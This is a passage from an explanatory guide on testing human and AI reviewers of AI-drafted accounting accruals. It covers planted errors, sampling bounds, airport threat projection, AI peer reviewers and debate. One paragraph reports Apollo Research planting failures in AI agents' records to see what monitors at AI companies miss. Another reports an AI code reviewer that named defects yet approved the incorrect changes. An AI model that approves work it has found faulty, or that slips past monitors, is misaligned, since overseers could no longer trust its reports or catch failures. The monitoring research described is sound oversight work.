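The company has to choose the size of the test beforehand. Suppose Owen misses one of 14 planted errors, and the tester adds eight more so that he can pass the 22-error test instead. A reviewer with a catch rate of 80% would then have a 7% chance of passing one test or the other, which is more than the 5% the company meant to allow.

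Each kind of error also needs its own test. The company requires its reviewers to catch 75% of missing suppliers, and showing that takes 11 more planted errors, all of them caught. The planted errors must also vary within each kind, because 14 copies of the same misread clause would test Owen little more than once.

### Estimating errors that nobody planted

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some fish, for example, mark them, release them, and later catch another sample. If half of the second sample have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

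Two people who review the same accruals separately can count errors this way. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 80%, so the 12 errors are probably about 80% of the total:

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) ÷ errors in common

This gives 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15 errors. Together the two have found 14 different errors, so about one remains. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of errors they have in common. If that number were only 6, the estimated total would be 20, and they would have found 16 and missed 4.

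The method assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some errors are easy for everybody. Suppose a batch has 10 easy errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 10 hard ones, which each catches 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and 8.5 of these are found by both. The estimated total is then 11 × 11 ÷ 8.5, or about 14, which suggests that the two together missed fewer than one error, when they actually missed 6.5 of the 20.

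AI reviewers can also make mistakes on the same items. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), the errors of six AI reviewers working alone had an average correlation of 0.33, because some items were hard for all of them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper.

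Human reviewers who all start from the AI system's list would be prone to overlook the same missing suppliers. The company can reduce this shared weakness by having one person work from the contracts and another from later payments. Even then, it's safer to treat the estimated total as a minimum.

### What a clean sample proves

The company can also test the finished accruals directly. If 1% are wrong, the chance that a random sample contains no errors is 0.99 raised to the sample size. That chance first falls below 5% at a sample size of 299, so finding no errors in a sample that large supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the escape rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives approximately the required sample size. Lijo uses the same bound to decide when people can stop checking an AI system's drafts. With a break-even error rate of 0.85%, that takes 352 checked drafts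 without a failure.

If the sample of 299 contains a single error, the company can't make the claim. It would need a sample of 473 accruals with only one error to do so. Even good reviews often fail this test. Owen's escape rate is 0.5%, and a sample of 299 of his accruals would contain no errors only 22% of the time.

The sample of 299 is for a claim about the process, so it can come from several months during which nothing important changed. A claim about a single batch needs a smaller sample. If a random sample of 211 of this month's 400 accruals has no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the batch contains fewer than four.

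These figures also hold only if the person checking the sample finds every error in it. If they find only 80% of the errors, the company needs to check 373 accruals without finding one. As with any measure of escapes, a good result may occur because the AI system made few errors, not because the review caught them.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have planted errors in routine work for much longer than companies have used AI. *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Route Fifty, 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, a system that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn at once whether it was fake. If it was, they have to examine the X-ray again without the added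 picture, because the bag could still contain a real weapon. Owen has to review the restored drafts for the same reason.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many fictional threats an airport needs before it can tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. If a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average.

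By that standard, if Marta and Owen were nearly equal, ten planted errors a month would be too few to rank them within half a year. But the company mainly needs to know whether each of them meets a minimum, and a gap as wide as theirs would show after one or two batches.

The researchers also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on the fictional threats were more likely to catch the smugglers, so the scores measure something useful. But the scores were too high, because screeners caught a larger share of the fictional items than of the smuggled ones, which they caught 79% of the time on average. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who catches 90% of fictional threats to catch 90% of real ones.

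Unrealistic images may be one cause. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* About a third either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and estimated that visibly misaligned weapons raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. When they left out the simplest bags, the rate fell by about ten points. For the accruals, this suggests that where testers plant an error could matter more than how neatly they plant it. A $100,000 error is much easier to find in a one-page contract with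 a fixed fee than in one with six amendments.

### Planted errors in AI work so far

Researchers have planted errors in AI work to measure human reviewers, as Dong and colleagues did with the teaching experts. There is much less evidence from ordinary workplaces, and most of what exists is advice. *Human review*, part of an audit guide from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney advises companies to occasionally inject errors into AI outputs, track how many the reviewers detect and share the results anonymously with the team.

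AI companies have begun testing their automated monitors this way. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, planted failures in records of real AI agents' work to see what a monitor at Anthropic and another at OpenAI would miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), also from Apollo, found no comparable public test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

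Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They would also give managers flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many the managers override. Both ideas seem sound, but the combined miss rate could be low even if the reviewers caught nothing, as long as the monitors caught nearly everything, so companies would have to report the human catch rate separately.

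It's also unclear whether planted errors make people better at reviewing, or only measure how good they are. Hunter and colleagues proposed a trial with at least 150 medical students to find out, but their paper has no results.

### Why a good score may not last

Planting errors makes errors more common, which by itself may raise the catch rate. Ten planted errors in a batch with 20 real ones raise the share of wrong drafts from 5% to 7.5%. If a better AI system made only four real errors, ten planted ones would raise the share from 1% to 3.5%. Owen might then be more alert during the test than in an ordinary month.

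Airports deal with this by planting threats all the time, so the score reflects normal working conditions, and the extra threats may keep screeners alert. The company could do the same by planting errors every month. For the doctors' drill, Hunter and colleagues suggest altering about one email in a thousand. At that rate, a monthly batch of 400 emails would get a planted error every two or three months, and a 14-error test would take almost three years. Planting ten errors a month is less realistic but would complete the test in two months.

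Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like. If the tester always changes an amount by exactly $100,000, Owen could learn to look for that difference and miss one of $93,000. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from people recognizing pictures they had seen before. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year. The researchers advise replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%. A company could retire each planted error after one use and have different people write new ones.

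Owen might also come to treat anything suspicious as a test. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only through the projection system may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that the threat isn't fictional, so they recommend keeping the covert tests. For accruals, the nearest equivalent to those tests is the blind second review, which looks for real errors.

Hunter and colleagues warn that the tests may also make staff anxious, or lead them to reject good AI advice or switch to AI tools that the company doesn't monitor. They recommend debriefing staff after every test. If Owen raised more false alarms after a test, that would suggest he had overcorrected.

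### When to test again

A result applies to the AI system, reviewer and procedure tested. If a new model stops misreading fees but starts applying the wrong accounting method, a test built on misread fees measures a skill that Owen no longer needs much. The company should test again after any change to the model, its instructions, the documents it reads, the reviewer, the investigation threshold or the time allowed for each draft. Between changes, a few planted errors every month would reveal a gradual decline.

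Real errors that surface later are another reason to retest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects found in AI-generated work, including how severe each one was, whether a person had reviewed the work and how long the defect took to find. If a supplier's invoice reveals an error of a kind that Owen caught in his test, the company should check whether his review has changed or the planted errors were too easy to catch.

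### After a failed test

A failed test raises doubts about work that people are already using. The company should hold the current batch until a second person has reviewed it, then recheck earlier batches, starting with the accruals where an error could do the most harm. It can usually stop at the last test Owen passed, but should go back further if the cause of the failure is older than that.

The test records help explain why Owen missed the error. If he never opened the contract, he may not have had enough time. If he opened it and misread the clause, he needs training or a second reader for difficult contracts. If he followed every step and no step would have exposed the error, the specification is at fault, and any other reviewer would probably have missed it too.

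Hunter and colleagues recommend a warning first, then training if the failures continue. If many people fail, they suggest changing how the organization makes the decision or, in the extreme, removing the AI system. Many European airports are stricter and require a screener who scores below the minimum to retrain and pass an image test before going back to work.

The company needs to plant new errors for the next test, and it shouldn't keep testing until Owen passes. A reviewer who catches 79% of errors has about a 4% chance of passing a single 14-error test, but about a 17% chance of passing at least one of five. If nothing about the review has changed since the last test, the company should count the old misses along with the new results.

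## Reviewing more, or harder, work than people can check alone

Even if Owen passed every test, the AI system could draft more accruals than he had time to check, or some that he lacked the knowledge to judge. Other AI systems can help with both problems, though they miss errors too.

### When output grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each developer completed, and by April 2026 the company had nearly reached it. The total number of proposed changes had tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

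The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%. People continued to approve about half of all changes without comment.

Even so, the share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. That is weak evidence that the reviews still worked, because counting reverts misses faults that nobody has found, faults that a developer repairs with a new change, and code that works but will be hard to maintain.

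The share of changes that are reverted can also fall simply because there are more changes. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while total changes per developer rose to 1.8 times. They also looked for a rise in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and found none, although they couldn't link a fix to the change that made it necessary. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out some harm. To find out what the thinner reviews missed, the company would have to plant errors or recheck a random sample of released changes.

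*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller gap in public AI software projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

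### Brief checks, samples and flags

Suppose the company grows and the AI system now drafts 1,600 accruals a month, of which 80 are wrong. Owen still has the 67 hours in which he used to check 400. He could glance at every draft, check a random sample properly, or check only the drafts that a second AI system flags. The table assumes that this AI reviewer flags 80% of the errors and that 80% of its flags are right:

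| How Owen spends his time | Hours | Errors caught, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One minute on every draft, Marta's way | 27 | 16 |
| A random 400 drafts, against the contracts | 67 | 18 |
| Flagged drafts only, against the contracts | 13 | 58 |
| Flagged drafts, then a random 320 of the rest | 67 | 61 |

Flags save so much time because four out of five flagged drafts contain an error, compared with one in 20 drafts picked at random. Even a much worse AI reviewer would be useful for choosing which drafts to check first.

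A random sample also lets Owen estimate how many errors remain. If he finds 18 errors in 400 random drafts, he can expect at least 54 in the other 1,200. He can't use the 58 errors he finds among the flagged drafts to estimate how many are in the 1,520 that the AI reviewer passed. The last row is therefore the best use of his time, even though he catches only about three more errors in the extra 54 hours.

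In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people overseeing an AI system that graded tests first tried to regrade every test themselves. When they realized they couldn't, they proposed checking a subset, such as tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. Checking a subset chosen by hunch can find more errors than checking a random one if the hunch is right, but the results can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

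### Errors that an AI reviewer can't flag

The 80% figures in the table come from a simulation of American food aid. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared ways to check benefits before states pay them. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if its overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of the total. States already measure this rate by intensively rechecking a random sample of cases, including new interviews. The simulation used those records to test three ways of correcting errors earlier:

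- In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of an error, and staff search the riskiest ones.
- In AI-based review, an AI system reads the case file and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check.
- In combined review, staff check the flags first, then search the cases without flags in order of risk.

Of the 27 states (counting Washington, D.C.) that started at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below 6%, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. In the typical state where both risk-based and combined review got below 6%, risk-based review cost about seven times as much as combined review.

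AI-based review did worst because some errors leave no trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a job, the file has no pay stub to contradict the application. California had enough AI-detectable errors that correcting them quickly brought the error rate below 6%, but in Massachusetts the rate was still above 6% after staff had reviewed every AI flag.

Combined review finds some of these hidden errors when staff search cases without flags. But once a case has a flag, staff check only the flagged item. If an application had an arithmetic mistake and left out a job, staff would correct only the arithmetic. This is one reason Washington, D.C., narrowly missed the target. It needed to eliminate about 57% of its payment errors by value, and combined review eliminated 55%.

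Owen faces the same risk with accruals. If the AI reviewer flags one for being in the wrong month, he should still check the amount. He also still has to check the contract register for missing suppliers.

The cost advantage depends on assumptions that favor the flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. Combined review remained cheaper in most states when he varied these figures, but nobody has tested such an AI system on real case files. The result for AI-based review was the most fragile, with between 14 and 27 states brought below 6% depending on which errors the AI could detect.

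### Filtering when most outputs are wrong

An AI system can produce many attempted proofs of a hard theorem, few of them valid, and an expert mathematician may need days to read one. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built an AI filter to maximize the catch rate (the share of invalid proofs it rejects) while capping the false-alarm rate (the share of valid proofs it rejects) at a set level, such as 5%.

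The method separates finding errors from confirming them. An AI model reads the whole proof, then progressively smaller parts of it, and lists possible errors. A second step checks whether each suspected error is real and whether it invalidates the proof. It rejects the proof if at least one suspected error is confirmed on both counts often enough in repeated checks. Confirming a specific error was easier for the model than judging a whole proof.

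On a set of research-level problems, with a 5% limit on false alarms, the filter caught 58% of the invalid proofs. Asking the same model to vote repeatedly on each whole proof caught 36%. If *v* is the share of proofs that are valid, the expert's workload is:

proofs read per valid proof kept = 1 + [(1 − *v*) × (1 − catch rate)] ÷ [*v* × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

If 5% of the proofs are valid, the expert reads about 9 proofs for each valid one with the new filter and 14 with voting. Across all of Nie and colleagues' tests, experts had to read 46% fewer invalid proofs on average, and 57% fewer after the researchers trained the model that confirms errors. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds using the same proofs they used to measure the results.

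With stronger models, the method also found mistakes in all 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI that it checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after correction.

For its accruals, a company should set a minimum catch rate and accept however many false alarms that requires, rather than copy the 5% limit. In mathematics, an expert reads everything the filter passes, so a missed error only wastes the expert's time. But if Owen checks only flagged accruals, any error the AI reviewer misses goes into the ledger.

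### What AI reviewers catch

In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best AI system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven omissions, including a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

Pooling different systems raised the total to 93, while running the same model three times found no more errors. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, cost about 30 cents per paper but made 512 comments on the ten papers. Litvak didn't check how many of the comments on other matters were right, so it's unclear how much effort reading them would take.

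The twelve reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* varied even more. The researchers planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Alharbi (2026) found much lower rates in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, which tested two older, openly available models on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

| | Planted errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
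| Litvak, psychology | 100 | 30% to 71% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | 177 | 1% to 71% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | 180 | 2% to 81% |
| Alharbi, ordinary instructions | 145 | 12% |
| Alharbi, instructions to verify | 145 | 22% |

In Alharbi's study, telling the models to compare numbers in the abstract with the results, and claims about figures with the figures themselves, nearly doubled their catch rate, but they still missed 78% of the errors. Giving them the figures along with the text lowered the catch rate. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they hadn't seen.

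How many errors stronger models catch also depends heavily on their instructions. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, caught 29% of the errors when asked in one sentence for a referee's report and 61% when given detailed instructions. It wrote programs to check the numbers when given the detailed instructions, but only read the paper and replied when given the short request.

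Even with the detailed instructions, it never downloaded the papers that an author cited, although it could. Another system, Skepthical, has to download them, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. However, the researchers built Skepthical themselves, and its lead disappeared in machine learning, probably because the other models already had better knowledge of that literature. For accruals, it is safer to have software open the contract for every draft than to leave that to the AI reviewer.

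An AI reviewer can also find an error and approve the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on plausible but incorrect code changes. At its high-effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 incorrect changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. A company that records only the verdict would lose those 16 findings.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that, on papers without planted errors, under 10% of the flags from most of these AI reviewers were clearly false. That figure is a share of their flags, not their false-alarm rate. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable: among the leading systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

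### Combining a person with an AI reviewer

If a person and an AI reviewer miss errors independently, an error escapes only when both miss it:

combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − person's catch rate) × (1 − AI's catch rate)

The teaching experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors, and Litvak's best AI system caught 71%. Together, they would catch 1 − (0.56 × 0.29), or 84%. Of 20 wrong accruals, the pair would find about 17, compared with 9 for the person and 14 for the AI system.

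Nobody has measured this 84%. The experts were judging scores for educational videos, and the AI system was looking for planted errors in psychology papers. Either could do much better or worse on the other's task, or on accruals. The example shows how much a second reviewer could add, but a company has to measure both rates on the same errors.

Shared blind spots lower the combined catch rate. Suppose 5 of the 20 errors are missing suppliers, which neither the person nor the AI system ever notices. The person, who catches 44% of all the errors, must then catch 59% of the other 15, and the AI system, which catches 71%, must catch 95% of them. If they work independently, together they would catch nearly all of those 15, but only 73% of the full 20, compared with 71% for the AI system alone.

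AI reviewers may also share blind spots with the AI system that wrote the draft. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found that they tended to be wrong in the same places, so using one to back up the other gained little.

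In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, by contrast, two of the best systems, Skepthical and Claude Code, found quite different errors. The correlation between the errors they caught was only 0.27 overall, and close to zero for citations and numbers. One system fetched the cited papers, while the other wrote its own programs. A company will probably gain more by giving the AI reviewer separate evidence, such as later payments, than by choosing another developer's model.

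Deferring to the AI can lower the combined catch rate more than shared blind spots do. Suppose the person reads the AI's report first, then looks less carefully at everything it passed and catches only 10% of the errors it missed. The combined rate falls to 0.71 + (0.29 × 0.10), or 74%. If the person also wrongly dismisses a fifth of the AI's correct flags, the rate falls to 60%, below the 71% the AI catches alone.

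*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes software that limits deference to the AI by making reviewers finish their own evaluation of a document before they see the AI's. It then highlights the differences. This preserves much of the reviewer's independence but saves no time on the first review. With 1,600 accruals, Owen could work this way on a random sample and use the AI's flags for the rest. The sample would also show how often he catches errors the AI misses, and how often it catches errors he misses.

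### Splitting the work into parts people can check

A reviewer who can't judge a whole output may still be able to check its parts. Suppose the AI system accrues $6 million for a bridge because it estimates that 60% of a $10 million contract is complete and the builder hasn't sent a bill. Each percentage point in that estimate is worth $100,000. Owen isn't an engineer, but he can confirm the price and the absence of bills, and he can check the AI's claim that 60% of the steel is in place against delivery notes. By splitting the accrual into these claims, he can see that he needs to ask an engineer whether 60% of the steel means 60% of the cost.

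*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a method like this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from AI answers. An AI system split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working without its help.

But on the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the AI's search results and quotations, without its verdict, raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on them too much.

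As people became better at the task, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and showing them the AI's opinion made them less accurate. A company that introduces such a tool should therefore test it again once reviewers have had some practice.

Splitting a task into smaller questions doesn't always help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI model break difficult questions into smaller ones and gave people the smaller ones it was unsure about. On the questions where the model had been least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points for long reading passages and 10 points for factual searches, but it didn't help them spot deception. The researchers suspect this was because the smaller questions were about what was said in a conversation rather than whether a speaker was being deceptive. Splitting up the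 review of an accrual could fail in the same way if every price and date were right but the contract was a sham.

### Tests and formal proofs

Tests let a reviewer judge code without understanding every line, as long as someone who knows the rules has written down the expected results. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions and had AI models review them. The catch rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed about the rule it was supposed to follow. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known points. In all five reviews, the AI criticized something else and said the method was correct. Nothing in the code showed which method the business wanted, but a test based on the written rule would fail and expose the bug.

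A formal proof goes further than a test, which covers only particular cases. The proof is written in a language such as Lean, so a computer can check every step. The reviewer doesn't have to follow the argument but must confirm that it proves the right statement. Suppose an AI agent proves that the accruals program always adds up suppliers' charges correctly. The proof could be flawless even if the program ignores credit notes, because the statement doesn't cover them.

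Nie and colleagues note that writing research proofs in this form still requires substantial resources. Many business outputs also have no suitable statement to prove. A computer can prove that a program multiplies 60% by $10 million correctly, but not that the bridge is 60% complete.

### Showing people the arguments on both sides

Another option is to have AI systems criticize the output and a person judge the criticism. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the person decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent points out its flaws.

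Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and took questions instead, accuracy didn't improve.

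Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a low score. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, which made the task harder than usual. Combining several judges' votes, with some counting more than others, raised accuracy to 65.3%. That still leaves about one answer in three wrong, which is too high an error rate for a company's accruals.

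An earlier test of simpler methods found no overall benefit. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI system was usually right and asked them to judge its answers to hard questions. Reading the system's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the system was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

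Both results suggest that Owen should ask the AI system for the strongest cases that its accrual for the bridge is too high and that it is too low, rather than just asking it to defend the accrual. Each case should come with documents he can check. If he still can't tell which is right, he needs to consult the engineer.

### Why keep a person in the review?

People and AI reviewers notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. Missing content accounted for 25% of people's comments but only 5% of the AI reviewers'. The AI reviewers commented far more on formatting. In 78% of cases where a person and an AI system had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed.

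In a further test, the researchers gave three AI reviewers the same changes that people had reviewed. The best one repeated only 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised and experts had confirmed. This suggests that replacing the people with AI reviewers would have lost most of what the people contributed. The 3.9% isn't a catch rate, though, because the scoring was strict and the AI reviewers may have found other valid problems.

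Part of the difference may come from how companies instruct their AI reviewers. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), security made up 19% of people's comments on code and 2% of the AI's. But when the AI did raise security problems, engineers acted on its comments about as often as on a colleague's. Better instructions might close some of the gap. They wouldn't help with facts that aren't in any file, which a person can find by calling the supplier or visiting the bridge.

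### When the automated check does better alone

In some tasks, adding a person barely improves accuracy. Xu and colleagues gave 1,586 questions to GPT-5-mini and to people recruited online. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers based on how confident each side was raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and those questions couldn't be identified from the model's confidence. The people weren't specialists, but the model was also small.

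AI judges can also do better than people at weighing arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated people with similar backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. AI reviewers also do checks that people rarely have time for. Several of the 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) praised AI reviews of published papers for examining the code. One thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI was better only at checking code.

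According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse.

The same choice arises for the 1,600 accruals. The AI reviewer flags 64 of the 80 errors and 16 correct drafts by mistake. Suppose it can also correct the amounts, so the company could let it act on its flags without Owen. It would fix the 64 errors, miss 16 and introduce errors into the 16 correct drafts, leaving 32 wrong accruals. If Owen spends 13 hours checking the flags, rejecting all the false ones and confirming 58 of the genuine errors, 22 wrong accruals remain, so his work is clearly useful.

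If the AI reviewer improved until 95% of its flags were right, then acting alone it would spoil only about 3 sound drafts and leave 19 wrong, while Owen would still leave 22. He reduces errors only if he rejects more false flags than he mistakenly dismisses genuine ones. With these figures, he stops helping once more than about 91% of the flags are right. The company could then have him check the drafts without flags and the contract register, where the remaining errors are.
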